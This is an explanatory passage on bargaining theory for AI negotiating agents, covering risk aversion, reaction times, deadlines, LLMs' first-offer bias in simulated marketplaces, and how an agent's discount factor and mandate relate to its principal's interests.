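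The 97.80 dollars that the agent gets from the present-biased buyer therefore cannot serve as a forecast. The experiments do support the direction of the effect, since people recognise impatience in others and ask for a little more because of it. But an agent that demanded 98% of a known sum would probably be refused, which would leave the agent worse off too. In all these experiments people bargained with other people, so the results don't show whether a person would be as generous or as stubborn with a program.

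Equal division was also unusually easy in the laboratory, because both students knew they were dividing 50 dollars. The piano buyer doesn't know that the seller would accept 400, so he can't tell whether a price of 470 is an even split or gives him less than a third of the gain. He may instead split the difference between two offers, and a patient agent can shift that midpoint by opening high and conceding slowly. Patience might earn more in such a sale than it did in Irvine, but these experiments did not measure that.

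## Risk aversion and when it costs a bargainer

A buyer whose offer is refused can lose the deal as well as time, because the owner may change her mind or another buyer may turn up before his next offer. How much a bargainer concedes to avoid that risk depends on how risk-averse he is.

Economists represent risk aversion with a utility function that flattens as the gain grows. Suppose the piano buyer values a gain of x dollars at √x. A coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing gives him an average utility of 5, half of √100. A sure 25 dollars also gives him 5. He would therefore trade the coin toss for any sure sum above 25 dollars, although the toss pays 50 on average.

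Risk aversion is distinct from both impatience and timidity. A man may wait a year for his money and still refuse to bet on a coin toss, while a keen gambler may want his winnings tonight. A timid buyer hates saying no to someone's face and pays the asking price even when refusing carries no risk. A risk-averse buyer may enjoy the argument and give way only when he might lose the deal. An AI agent that haggles without embarrassment could still be risk-averse.

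### The Nash solution with a cautious buyer

If a risk-neutral AI agent sells the piano to this buyer and gains x dollars, Nash's rule picks the x that maximises x × √(100 − x). The derivative is zero when 2(100 − x) = x, so x is 66.67. The agent gets two thirds of the surplus, and the piano sells for 466.67 dollars instead of 450.

At an even split, moving a dollar from the buyer to the agent raises the agent's gain by 2% but lowers the buyer's utility by only about 1%, because a square root changes half as fast, in percentage terms, as the number under it. The product therefore rises. Further transfers keep raising it until the agent has 66.67 dollars, where a dollar is worth 1.5% to each of them.

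The same comparison shows that when one party becomes more risk-averse, the Nash bargaining solution gives the other party at least as much as before. Greater risk aversion makes a party's utility curve more concave, which can only lower the percentage that one more dollar adds to its utility gain from the deal. At the old split, moving money to the other side now raises the Nash product. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler published a version of this theorem in 1981, and Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, count it among the most frequently quoted results in the field.

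If the buyer's utility is a power of his gain, xᵃ, his share against a risk-neutral seller is a/(1 + a). The sure sum that he would accept in place of the coin toss determines a, and therefore what he gets:

| Sure sum worth as much to the buyer as the coin toss | Buyer's gain from the piano sale |
|---|---|
| 50 dollars (risk-neutral) | 50.00 |
| 45 dollars | 46.50 |
| 40 dollars | 43.10 |
| 30 dollars | 36.50 |
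| 25 dollars (square root) | 33.30 |

In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen described how this weakness might show up in haggling. Suppose the agent asks for 70 dollars of the surplus and the buyer offers 50. Giving in would lose the agent 20 of its 70 dollars, so it would accept up to a 28.6% risk of collapse instead. The buyer's utility would fall from √50 to √30 if he gave in, a loss of 22.5%, so he would accept at most a 22.5% risk. On Zeuthen's principle, the party that tolerates less risk makes the next concession, in this case the buyer. A risk-neutral buyer would tolerate 40%, and the agent would have to concede. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues recount how John Harsanyi used this principle to arrive at the Nash bargaining solution.

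### A chance of collapse after every refusal

It is odd that risk aversion matters here, since the buyer gets his 33.33 dollars for certain. Roth attributed the effect to "strategic risk", each side's uncertainty about what the other will do. Volij and Winter object that the probabilities describing this uncertainty lie outside Nash's model, which leaves their effect on the outcome doubtful.

In the 1986 paper by Binmore and colleagues, the parties take turns making offers as before, but neither minds waiting. Instead, each refusal carries a chance that something ends the talks. Suppose that chance is 5% and a collapse leaves both sides with nothing. Let the surplus be 1, x the agent's share when it proposes, and y its share when the buyer proposes.

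1. When the buyer proposes, the agent can take y now or have a 95% chance of x. It accepts y = 0.95x.
2. When the agent proposes, the buyer can take 1 − x now or have a 95% chance of 1 − y. He is indifferent when √(1 − x) = 0.95 × √(1 − y). Squaring both sides gives 1 − x = 0.9025(1 − y).
3. Together these give 1 − x = 0.9025(1 − 0.95x), so x = 0.0975 / 0.142625 = 0.684.

The agent gets $68.40 if it makes the first offer and $64.90 if the buyer does. If the risk per refusal falls to 1%, these amounts become $67.00 and $66.30, and both approach the Nash solution of $66.70 as the risk goes to zero.

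The whole effect comes from the second step. This buyer treats a 5% risk as a risk-neutral buyer would treat a 9.75% risk. He takes a sure 31.60 dollars over a 95% chance of 35.10, which is worth 33.30 on average. Since he accepts the first offer, neither side runs the risk. But the agent needs to know the buyer's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral buyer would refuse 31.60, because he could expect about 48.70 after refusing, and the agent would then face the 5% risk without gaining anything.

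The breakdown game also gives a firmer answer than Nash's rule when people dislike gambles for a reason other than a flattening utility curve. Volij and Winter use Menahem Yaari's theory, in which a person values every dollar equally but weights probabilities pessimistically. Suppose the buyer treats any probability p as p². He counts a coin toss as a 25% chance, so he too would trade it for 25 dollars. In the breakdown game he counts a 95% chance as 90.25%, and the agent again gets 68.40 dollars if it makes the first offer. But Nash's rule now gives an even split, because his utility for sure sums is a straight line. Volij and Winter prove that, under this theory, making one of two risk-averse parties more risk-averse does not change the Nash division between them, and that the breakdown game no longer leads to that division. But Kodritsch (2012) found that other ways of misweighting probabilities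 can produce several equilibria, some with delay.

### Waiting and breakdown give different answers

As the pressure to agree becomes small, the time version and the breakdown-risk version of the alternating-offers game approach different Nash bargaining solutions. In the time version, a party's utility function records how he trades a smaller sum now against a larger one later, and need not reflect his attitude to gambles. Suppose a buyer and a seller each lose 5% of the value of any sum with each week's wait. In the limit they split the gains evenly, however much the buyer dislikes risk. If instead neither minds delay but the talks might collapse, the buyer's risk aversion could reduce his share to a third.

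Risk aversion is easy to confuse with impatience because economists often write the utility of receiving x at time t as √x × δᵗ, where the curve √x affects both. Roth (1989), in *Risk Aversion and the Relationship between Nash's Solution and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, treats the effect of risk attitudes on Nash's solution and on Rubinstein's game together. In a model with discounting, however, changing the curve while holding δ fixed also changes the bargainer's patience. Someone with utility √x and δ = 0.95 ranks every pair of dated sums exactly as someone with utility x and δ = 0.9025 does. The curve makes him more impatient, and he gets a smaller share as a result.

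The disagreement point also differs between the two versions. Suppose both sides are risk-neutral and, if the talks collapse, a dealer takes the piano and leaves the seller with a gain of 30 dollars. In the breakdown version, that 30 dollars is her disagreement point, so she gets 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65 dollars. In the time version, the talks never collapse, so disagreement means haggling forever, which is worth nothing to either side, and she gets 50 dollars. If both pressures operate, the survey's formula multiplies the 30 dollars by λ/(λ + r), where λ is the rate at which talks collapse and r is her discount rate. If both rates are 5% a week, the disagreement point is 15 dollars and she gets 57.50.

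The time version suits two firms that have nobody else to deal with and are each losing revenue every month until they agree. The breakdown version suits a sale in which a rival bidder may appear or the buyer's circumstances may suddenly change. When an agent and a person settle a price within an afternoon, hardly any interest accrues, so the risk of losing the deal probably matters more than either side's discount rate.

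### Deals that are themselves gambles

Now suppose the buyer doesn't know exactly what the piano is worth to him. It will turn out to be worth either 480 or 520 dollars, with equal chances, and his utility is still the square root of his gain. At the old price of 466.67 he would gain either 13.33 or 53.33 dollars. An extra dollar now adds about 1.9% to his average utility instead of 1.5%, because it adds so much if the piano is worth only 480. The Nash price falls to about 462.80 dollars, which raises his average gain from 33.33 to 37.20. This uncertain gain is worth as much to him as a sure 34.30, so he is better off than when he knew the piano's value.

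White (2008), in *Prudence in Bargaining*, shows that the party whose payoff becomes risky usually receives more, because risk makes people bargain "more patiently". The motive resembles prudence, which makes people save more when their income is uncertain. White also finds that when a person's aversion to a given risk declines as he gets richer, the effect can be strong enough to make the risky payoff the better one to have, as it is here.

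*Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) gives the stronger exception. A party who might end up worse off with a deal than without one needs compensation for agreeing to it, and the more risk-averse he is, the more he needs. Suppose the piano's soundboard is equally likely to be sound or cracked, and nobody can tell which before the sale. The piano is worth 600 dollars to the buyer if the soundboard is sound and 400 if it is cracked, so at a price of 450 he either gains 150 dollars or loses 50.

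Square-root utility is undefined for losses, so let the buyer's utility from a gain of g dollars be 1 − e^(−0.005g). This buyer would pay 24 dollars to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 100. The Nash price is then 439.70 dollars, compared with 450 for a risk-neutral buyer. Doubling his risk aversion, from 0.005 to 0.01, lowers the price to 430.20.

The original penalty still applies. The risk costs the first of these buyers 24 dollars, which leaves the deal creating about 76 dollars of value, and he gets a little over 36 of it, slightly less than half. He pays less only because his compensation for the risk is far larger than the penalty.

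A seller who can carry the risk does better by taking it on. If the agent promises to refund 200 dollars if the soundboard turns out to be cracked, the buyer's gain becomes certain and the Nash price rises to 553 dollars. The agent's principal then makes 53 dollars on average after refunds, compared with 39.70 without the promise. The buyer also does better, with a certain gain of 47 dollars instead of a gamble worth about 36 to him. The exception that favours cautious bargainers therefore lasts only while the risk can't be shifted to the side that minds it less, and a firm selling through an agent can often take on that risk.

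In a laboratory experiment, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, had pairs negotiate a fixed payment to one player while the other kept whatever remained of a random sum. The players who bore the risk extracted a premium for it, as the theory suggests. But the less risk-averse among them gained the most, the reverse of the pattern in the cracked-piano example, perhaps because they pressed harder for the premium. Disagreements also became more common as the risk grew.

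### What the effect is worth

Murnigham, Roth and Schoumaker (1985), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, ran three experiments to test the theory's predictions that risk aversion hurts a bargainer in most settings but stops hurting when an agreement could turn out worse than none. The results modestly supported the predictions. At the stakes used in these experiments, risk aversion affected agreements less than focal points did, which are outcomes that stand out, such as an equal split. The many even splits in the Irvine experiment suggest that focal points influenced those agreements too.

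Risk aversion should have small effects at small stakes. The buyer with utility √x treats his gain from the piano as though he owned nothing else. If he has 10,000 dollars in savings and his utility is the square root of everything he owns, the agent gets 50.03 dollars, and his risk aversion costs him 3 cents. In a laboratory game for pocket money, a student who thought this way would be indistinguishable from a risk-neutral one. The modest effect that Murnighan and colleagues found implies that people judge a gamble partly by itself rather than against their total wealth. We can infer little from it about larger deals, because the cost of risk aversion grows roughly with the square of the surplus while the surplus is small relative to wealth.

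How much risk aversion costs the seller of a house depends on her situation. Suppose the house is worth 300,000 dollars to its owner, who has no other wealth, and the sale creates a surplus of 100,000. If her utility is the square root of her total wealth, she gets 49,071 dollars of the surplus when bargaining with a risk-neutral buyer, 929 less than half. But if she has already signed for another house, she may see a failed sale as a disaster. If her utility is then the square root of her gain alone, she gets 33,333 dollars, so her fear of losing the sale costs her 16,667.

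### Whose risk attitude an agent brings

A firm with many small deals has good reason to be close to risk-neutral about each one. If it runs 10,000 negotiations, each with a 5% chance of collapse and a gain of 50 dollars otherwise, about 500 will collapse, and the total gain will almost always be within half a percent of 475,000 dollars. The firm can therefore bargain for the best average result without worrying about any one sale. This works only if the sales fail independently of one another. A fault in the agent's software or a press report that drives buyers away could end thousands of talks at once, so the firm has reason to be cautious about such events.

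A person selling one house can't average her losses over many sales, even if her agent serves 10,000 other sellers. Suppose a buyer offers her a gain of 60,000 dollars, and the agent estimates that holding out has an 85% chance of bringing 72,000. The expected gain from holding out is 61,200, so a risk-neutral agent refuses the offer. If her utility is the square root of the gain, she would prefer any certain gain above 52,020 to holding out, so she would accept. Refusing slightly raises the average gain across the developer's customers, but she bears the 15% chance of no sale. She could share in that average only if the developer paid her when a sale collapsed. An agent that acts risk-neutral may still win her a better price if the buyer believes it, but this tactic doesn't make her less averse to losing the sale.

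An agent built on a language model, if given no attitude to risk, acts on whatever leaning its training produced. A tester can look for that leaning as economists do with people, by offering the model a choice between a coin toss for 100 dollars and a rising series of sure sums, and noting where it switches to the sure sum. A switch at 50 dollars suggests risk neutrality, and one at 25 suggests the risk aversion of the square-root buyer. But a single series is weak evidence of a stable trait. The switching point should stay in proportion when the sums are in thousands, and it should not move when the question describes the same outcomes as losses from 100 dollars. The same attitude should also appear in a live negotiation, which is the hardest of these to check. A model may answer the coin toss by calculating the average, as in a textbook problem, then settle early in a real sale because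 its training favoured agreement.

Instability would cost the principal money. By the figures in the table above, an agent whose switching point is 45 dollars under one wording and 25 under another would give up 3.50 dollars to a risk-neutral counterpart under the first wording and 16.70 under the second. A result for one model also may not hold for its successor. A principal would do better to state the rule outright, such as how much risk of losing the deal the agent may take for each extra thousand dollars, and then test whether the agent follows it.

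## Reaction time, offer frequency and deadlines

In the alternating-offers game, a refusal costs both sides the time until the next offer, and until now that interval has been the same whoever refused. An AI agent can counter within a second, while a person has to read the message, think and type. Whether this earns the agent a larger share depends on what speed means, because the word covers four different things:

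- Offer frequency is how often a party makes offers.
- Reaction time is how long a party needs, after rejecting an offer, to make a counteroffer.
- Arriving first means getting an offer in ahead of rivals who want the same deal.
- Acting last means making an offer so close to a deadline that the other side has no time to counter.

### One second against sixty

Suppose an agent is selling the piano, and its principal and the buyer are equally patient, with the same discount rate r. After rejecting an offer, the agent needs D₁ seconds to counter and the buyer needs D₂. A refusal by the agent therefore delays the deal by D₁, which gives it a discount factor of e^(−rD₁) for that step, and a refusal by the buyer gives him e^(−rD₂). Each side still offers just enough to make the other indifferent, so the agent's share when it opens is

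(1 − e^(−rD₂)) / (1 − e^(−r(D₁ + D₂)))

For times this short, the fraction simplifies as it did for unequal patience. Here the common rate r cancels, which leaves

D₂ / (D₁ + D₂)

If the agent takes 1 second to counter and the buyer takes 60, the agent gets 60/61 of the 100 dollars. That is $98.36 for the agent and $1.64 for the buyer, even though they are equally patient. Who makes the first offer has almost no effect on the split.

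As before, the proposer keeps the value that would be lost to delay if the other side refused. A refusal causes a minute's delay when the agent proposes but only a second's delay when the buyer does. The split settles where each side would lose the same amount by refusing, because a second's delay on the agent's $98.36 costs as much as a minute's delay on the buyer's $1.64.

Making offers more often has the same effect. Suppose that each second one side, chosen at random, makes an offer, and that the agent is chosen 60 times out of 61 on average. It again expects 60/61 of the surplus. This holds only if an offer lapses when the other side doesn't accept it, so that each refusal uses up a second.

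If the discount rates differ, the agent's share becomes r₂D₂ / (r₁D₁ + r₂D₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the discount rates of the seller it represents and the buyer, and D₁ and D₂ are the agent's and the buyer's response times. A fast agent can therefore make up for an impatient seller. If the seller loses 6% a day by waiting and the buyer loses 0.1%, an agent that responds 60 times as fast as the buyer gets her an even split.

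With equal rates, small changes in the circumstances move the prediction a long way:

| Situation | Agent counters after | Buyer counters after | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer thinks about each reply | 1 second | 60 seconds | 98.36 dollars |
| Buyer has his next price ready | 1 second | 5 seconds | 83.33 dollars |
| Buyer uses an equally fast agent | 1 second | 1 second | 50.00 dollars |
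| Buyer uses a faster agent | 1 second | 0.25 seconds | 20.00 dollars |
| Seller's agent reasons at length before replying | 120 seconds | 60 seconds | 33.33 dollars |

The last row is realistic, because a language model that reasons at length can easily take longer than a person who has already decided. The fourth row is harder to believe. In it, three quarters of a second moves 30 dollars from one principal to the other, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two times.

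### What a minute costs

At an interest rate of 5% a year, a buyer who refuses 1.64 dollars and waits a minute for his turn loses less than a millionth of a dollar. The formula gives 98.36 for any loss above zero, however small, but a real buyer has no reason to give up 48 dollars to avoid a loss he could not notice.

The buyer's time is a more serious cost. At 20 dollars an hour, a minute of thinking costs him 33 cents, while a second of the agent's time costs almost nothing. As in the fixed-cost game, this difference favours the agent even more and gives a buyer who foresees the outcome no reason to start, since about five minutes of haggling would use up his 1.64 dollars.

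A minute's delay costs much more when the deal could fall through. Suppose there is a 10% chance each hour that someone else will take the piano and leave both sides with nothing. A minute's delay then costs about 18 cents of the surplus. The formula is the same, with the rate of collapse in place of r. Fast replies therefore matter most where prices move or stock runs out during the negotiation.

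In other sales, reaction times don't matter. In the Irvine experiment by Kim and colleagues, each refusal delayed payment by a week or more, so a student who countered in one second would have lost as much by refusing as one who took a minute.

People may also refuse 1.64 dollars. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, in which the players had unequal discount factors, found that fairness, learning and rationality all influenced the outcome. The model that best fitted the data included a bias towards refusing unequal offers. Vollstädt (2011), in *Power Asymmetry and Escalation in Bargaining*, found that unequal power led to more repeated refusals and costly delay, and that getting players to take the other side's perspective did not reduce either.

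An agent has to allow for this. If a refusal ended the talks and buyers accepted an even split as readily as the monthly students in Irvine did, demanding 98.36 dollars would earn more on average than offering an even split only if buyers accepted that demand almost half the time.

### Choosing when to make an offer

The alternating-offers game makes each side counter as soon as it can and keeps the agent silent while the buyer thinks. In an ordinary exchange of messages, either side can write at any time or not at all. *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers* (Perry and Reny, 1993) lets players choose when to make offers, but makes them wait a fixed time after each offer before making another. If players can react to each other's offers almost instantly, the outcomes are efficient and resemble Rubinstein's. If reacting takes time, equilibria with delay become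 possible, and the longest possible delay grows without limit as reaction times increase.

József Sákovics's *Delay in bargaining games with complete information* (1993) also models bargaining in continuous time between parties who know each other's preferences, and finds multiple subgame-perfect equilibria. So once a slow person can choose when to write, the theory no longer guarantees a deal at the first offer, and the 98 dollars depend heavily on the fixed order of turns.

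Smith (1998), in *Rethinking Bargaining Theory*, questions whether making an offer is an advantage. If it were, he argues, bargainers would rush to propose, and long negotiations would be full of offers instead of silences. In his model each side prefers the other to make the next offer, because whoever ends the silence must concede the whole gain from ending it. A party can strengthen its position by staying silent and forcing the other to make all the approaches. Smith's paper is an early draft with few results, and he accepts that his approach gives up the single predicted outcome that made Rubinstein's model attractive.

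His argument points to a mistake that a fast agent could easily make. Suppose it asks 490 dollars for the piano, gets no reply for 20 seconds, and lowers its price to 480, then 470, then 460. The buyer may still be typing a reply to the first message, and the delay has already lowered the price by 30 dollars. The agent's short reaction time helps it only if it waits for a reply before making another offer.

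There is a little evidence on whether language models gain by making the first offer. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiations over a camera in which the seller opened at 520 dollars with ones in which the buyer opened. Opening first lowered the average price from 432 to 423 dollars for a buyer using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 455 to 435 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, but raised it from 476 to 486 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google has since replaced all three models, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

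Silence can also signal patience, as it did for the buyer who stayed silent for nearly 17 rounds in the earlier example. Admati and Perry (1987) show in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* that such delay does not vanish as the minimum time between offers shrinks. A silence is convincing only if it lasts long enough to deter a hurried buyer from copying it, and faster software doesn't change the time needed.

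Field data suggest that the value of a quick reply depends on which side sends it. In *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, Fong studied millions of eBay negotiations. The longer either party took to reply, the less likely the other was to make a counteroffer. Talks were more likely to fail when the seller was slow, but the seller was more likely to accept the buyer's offer when the buyer was slow. These effects appeared even with delays under six hours and with cheap goods, and Fong finds them consistent with delay signaling bargaining power. A buying agent on such a site might therefore do better by waiting a few hours than by countering in a second, while a selling agent should reply promptly.

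Reaction times can also reveal how much a person is willing to pay. People tend to decide quickly when they have a clear preference and slowly when they are close to indifferent. In two-stage bargaining experiments, Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, found that buyers were slower to reject an offer when they were giving up a larger surplus. If one piano buyer refuses a price of 470 dollars at once and another takes 15 seconds to refuse it, the second probably values the piano more, and a seller who notices has reason to hold firm with him. An agent can time every reply to the millisecond, and it can send its own replies after a constant delay so that their timing reveals nothing.

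### The last offer before a deadline

Suppose the piano talks end at noon, with no deal possible afterwards. The buyer needs 10 seconds to read and accept an offer, and 60 seconds to work out and send a counteroffer. If the agent's offer arrives at 11:59:30, he has time to accept it but not to counter. Refusing leaves him with nothing, so a buyer who cares only about money would accept any price under 500 dollars. His earlier offers don't help him, because the agent can refuse them all and still send its own in the last minute.

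The buyer can reverse this by preparing. If he types an offer of 401 dollars beforehand and sends it with one click at 11:59:55, the agent can still accept, since it needs only a second. It can't usefully counter, because the buyer would need 10 seconds to read and accept its message. It must therefore choose between a gain of 1 dollar and nothing. The advantage goes to the party whose offer can arrive latest and still be accepted, so an agent that accepts within a second is more exposed to a last-moment offer than a person who needs ten. The agent's principal could prevent this by forbidding it ever to accept a low price, if she could make that rule binding and the buyer knew of it.

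Last-second offers also require control over when a message arrives. Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, add a random delay to the transmission of every offer. In their equilibrium, the players wait at first, then make and reject offers, and either agree late or, sometimes, miss the deadline. On average they divide the surplus almost evenly.

The piano sale shows how random delay weakens the fast side. The agent's final offer must arrive after 11:59:00, when the buyer no longer has time to counter, and before 11:59:50, when he no longer has time to accept. Suppose transmission takes anywhere from 0 to 100 seconds, with every time equally likely. An offer sent at 11:59:00 then has a 50% chance of arriving too late. Even if it claims almost all of the 100 dollars, it is worth only about 50 on average, no more than the agent would get from an even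 split agreed that morning. Sending it sooner reduces the risk of missing the deadline but sometimes gives the buyer time to counter. If transmission never takes more than 50 seconds, the agent can send its offer at 11:59:00 without that risk. Ma and Manove's near-even split comes from an equilibrium in which both players behave alike, so it doesn't show what happens when one side is much faster.

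Sometimes nobody knows exactly when the deadline will come, as when a seller expects another buyer to call at some point in the afternoon. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) shows that rational bargainers may then engage in brinkmanship by copying the demands of people who never give way. This also produces a rush of deals just before the deadline.

A player can even gain from not knowing how much time is left. In *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025), the players must choose between two courses of action and cannot compensate each other with money. Suppose one course is worth 10 to a player, the other is worth 4, and disagreement is worth nothing. If the other side insists at the last moment on the course worth 4, a player who knows the time accepts it. A player who thinks there is an even chance of another offer, and expects that offer to be the course worth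 10, values refusing at 5 and refuses. The other side can foresee this, so it has to give way near the deadline to save the deal.

This could apply to AI agents, because a language model has access to the time only if the surrounding software provides it. An agent that lacks this information can't time a last-second offer, but such an offer might not work against it either. The result doesn't apply directly to price negotiations, where the parties can divide the gain in any proportion.

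### First among rival sellers

A fast seller can also win because the buyer accepts its offer before hearing from the others, even if neither side would lose anything by waiting. Suppose three sellers have equally good pianos and would each accept 400 dollars. If the buyer's agent waits for all three offers, the sellers have to undercut each other, and the price should fall towards 400. If it takes the first offer below 500 dollars, the fastest seller can charge 499 and keep nearly the whole surplus.

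In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Arizona State University found that language models tend to take the first offer. They built a simulated market in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. An assistant can search for businesses, message them and pay for one of the orders they propose. The customers wanted restaurant meals or contractors' services. Each asked for one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating, and an order that lacked any of these was worth nothing. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 and 300.

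Every model tested chose the first proposal to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. The models hardly ever chose the third proposal. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but the ratio was only 4.5 in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 was buying contractors' services and chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

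A business's position in the search results mattered much less. Given three identical businesses in varying order, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The much smaller Qwen3-4B picked the third business 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. The stronger models could therefore compare options they saw together, but tended not to wait for later ones.

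Bansal and colleagues conclude that assistants settle for the first acceptable offer, and warn that businesses may gain more from faster replies than from better products. The selection rates alone don't measure how much quality or money a customer would lose, since an assistant that takes the first of several equally good offers loses nothing. Another of their experiments suggests the loss can be large. When they increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They hypothesize that assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor offers that arrived early.

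*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 language models, including GPT-5.4, choose between New York hotels in 3,600 tasks, and repeated each task with the order of the options reversed. Five small or weak models chose the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, whatever its price or quality. The other 23 responded to the options themselves, although some still leaned towards one position. Because the models saw all the hotels at once, the benchmark measures the effect of list order and doesn't test whether they would wait for a second offer. Nobody appears to have repeated the Microsoft test of arrival order on 2026 models.

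In one experiment, a 2026 model erred in the opposite direction. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) put 11 buying and 11 selling agents in a double auction, a market in which both sides post prices and a trade happens when two prices meet. Each round lasted at most 300 turns, and six trades would have realised all the possible gains. GPT-5.4 agents averaged about three trades a round, compared with between five and seven in the 1962 human experiment that the study copied. They kept improving their prices by one cent without closing the gap, and realised only 36% to 67% of the possible gains. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini made nearly six trades a round and realised 79% to 91%. The agents were told to maximise profit but not how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading. We can't infer from GPT-5.4's reluctance to settle in this auction what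 it would do as a shopper with one good offer in hand and others on the way.

A marketplace could remove the reward for answering first by holding all proposals for a minute and delivering them together. Agents would then choose from a list, and the stronger models in both studies handled list order fairly well. The weakest models would probably still buy whatever was listed first.

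## Whose cost of delay governs an AI negotiator

When the piano seller bargains for herself, her discount factor determines which offers she refuses and measures what each refusal costs her. When an agent bargains for her, it decides when to hold out, and a round of talks between two programs takes seconds, but she still bears the cost of a late sale. The formula for dividing the surplus needs one δ for her side, which could be either the one that guides the agent's refusals or the one that measures her own cost of delay.

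*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) distinguishes strategic patience from economic patience. Strategic patience is the discount factor the agent acts on from one round to the next, while economic patience is the discount factor that reflects the principal's real loss from delay. The principal chooses the agent's strategic patience when she deploys it, but her economic patience depends on her rent, her savings and how long a round takes.

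Applying a weekly discount factor to every round of bargaining can be expensive. Suppose a seller and a buyer each lose a tenth of the value with every week of waiting, and both use agents that take ten seconds a round. Each principal really loses less than two millionths of the value per round, and they should split the surplus evenly. But if the seller enters 0.9, her factor per week, and her agent applies it to every round, the agent will act as though she lost half her gain in just over a minute. If the buyer's agent has the right figure, the formula gives the seller less than a cent of a 100-dollar surplus.

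Commercial agents may have no setting for a discount factor. Liang and Xu note that procurement systems such as Pactum and Arkestro work from contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules. An agent's strategic patience then depends on how many rounds it may use and how soon it falls back to a worse price.

### Which one moves the price

Suppose the buyer answers once a week, so the seller's economic patience is 0.9 a round, the same as his. She sets her agent to 0.99. As in the earlier sale with these factors, the agent asks for 91.70 dollars and refuses anything below 90.80. Her rent doesn't affect the refusal because the agent's calculation leaves it out. If the buyer knows the setting and expects it to stand, he agrees to 91.70 at once. If she had bargained with her own factor of 0.9, she would have opened at 52.60.

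If the deal is immediate, she loses nothing to delay and keeps the whole gain from the agent's higher discount factor. If the buyer takes weeks to give way, her own factor determines what the deal is worth to her. A gain of 91 dollars after six refusals is worth about 48.40 to her today, slightly more than the 47.40 that a buyer would have offered her at the start if she had bargained for herself. After a seventh refusal it is worth 43.50, and she would have done better to accept at the start. The agent, discounting at 0.99, would still value that outcome at 84.80 and treat the delay as worthwhile.

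Whether the buyer gives way depends on whether he expects her to step in. Suppose the agent repeats one demand every week and refuses everything else. The buyer thinks that after each refusal there is some chance that the seller will dismiss the agent and bargain herself, in which case he makes the next offer and keeps 52.60 dollars. The agent can then ask for no more than the following amounts without provoking a refusal:

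| Buyer's estimate of the chance of an override each week | Most the agent can get for the seller |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100.00 dollars |
| 1% | 95.70 dollars |
| 5% | 83.70 dollars |
| 10% | 75.10 dollars |
| 25% | 63.60 dollars |
| 100% | 52.60 dollars |

If the buyer rules out an override by the seller, only the agent's instructions affect the price. If he is certain of one, he bargains as though he were dealing with her directly, and the price reflects her own cost of delay. If he thinks there is even a 10% chance of an override, the agent loses more than half of what it could add to her 52.60. The seller's real intentions matter only as far as he can infer them. If she would never interfere but he thinks she might, the agent needs weeks of refusals to get the full amount.

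### Open and hidden mandates

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a board of directors that authorises an agent to buy a house for 16,000 dollars "but not a cent more", although the house is worth 20,000 to the buying side. The board cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this, and has not already tied himself to a higher price, he accepts the 16,000. The tactic requires instructions that are hard to change and a seller who can see that they are. Schelling's other example is a messenger whom the principal has sent too far away to recall before time runs out. An AI agent's instructions are usually easy to change, because its principal can reach it from her phone.

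Schelling also pointed out that an agent may have incentives of its own. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. An AI agent has such an incentive only if its developer or operator gives it one.

In 1989 the economist Stephen Jones studied bargaining in which both sides send delegates. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) then showed in *Observable Contracts* that when players act through agents whose contracts everyone knows, any outcome that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the piano sale, every price from 400 to 500 dollars is such an outcome, so publicly known contracts can support any of them.

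A one-offer game illustrates the difference between an open mandate and a hidden one. The buyer offers either 420 or 480 dollars, and the seller's side accepts or refuses. If the seller answers for herself, she accepts 420, because a gain of 20 dollars is better than nothing, and the buyer knows it. If she sends an agent instead, it may be flexible and accept either price, or firm and refuse anything below 480. When the buyer can't see the agent's instructions, offering 420 gains him 80 dollars from a flexible agent and nothing from a firm one, while offering 480 gains him 20 dollars for certain. He therefore offers 480 only if he thinks the agent is more than 75% likely to be firm.

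| What the buyer knows or believes | Seller's gain with a firm agent | Seller's gain with a flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| He can read the instructions | 80 dollars | 20 dollars |
| He can't read them and thinks a firm agent is less than 75% likely | 0 dollars | 20 dollars |
| He can't read them and thinks a firm agent is more than 75% likely | 80 dollars | 80 dollars |

A firm mandate earns the seller 60 dollars if the buyer can see it. If the mandate is hidden, a firm agent never earns her more than a flexible one, whatever the buyer believes, and it may lose the sale. The buyer can work this out too, so he has reason to doubt that a hidden mandate is firm.

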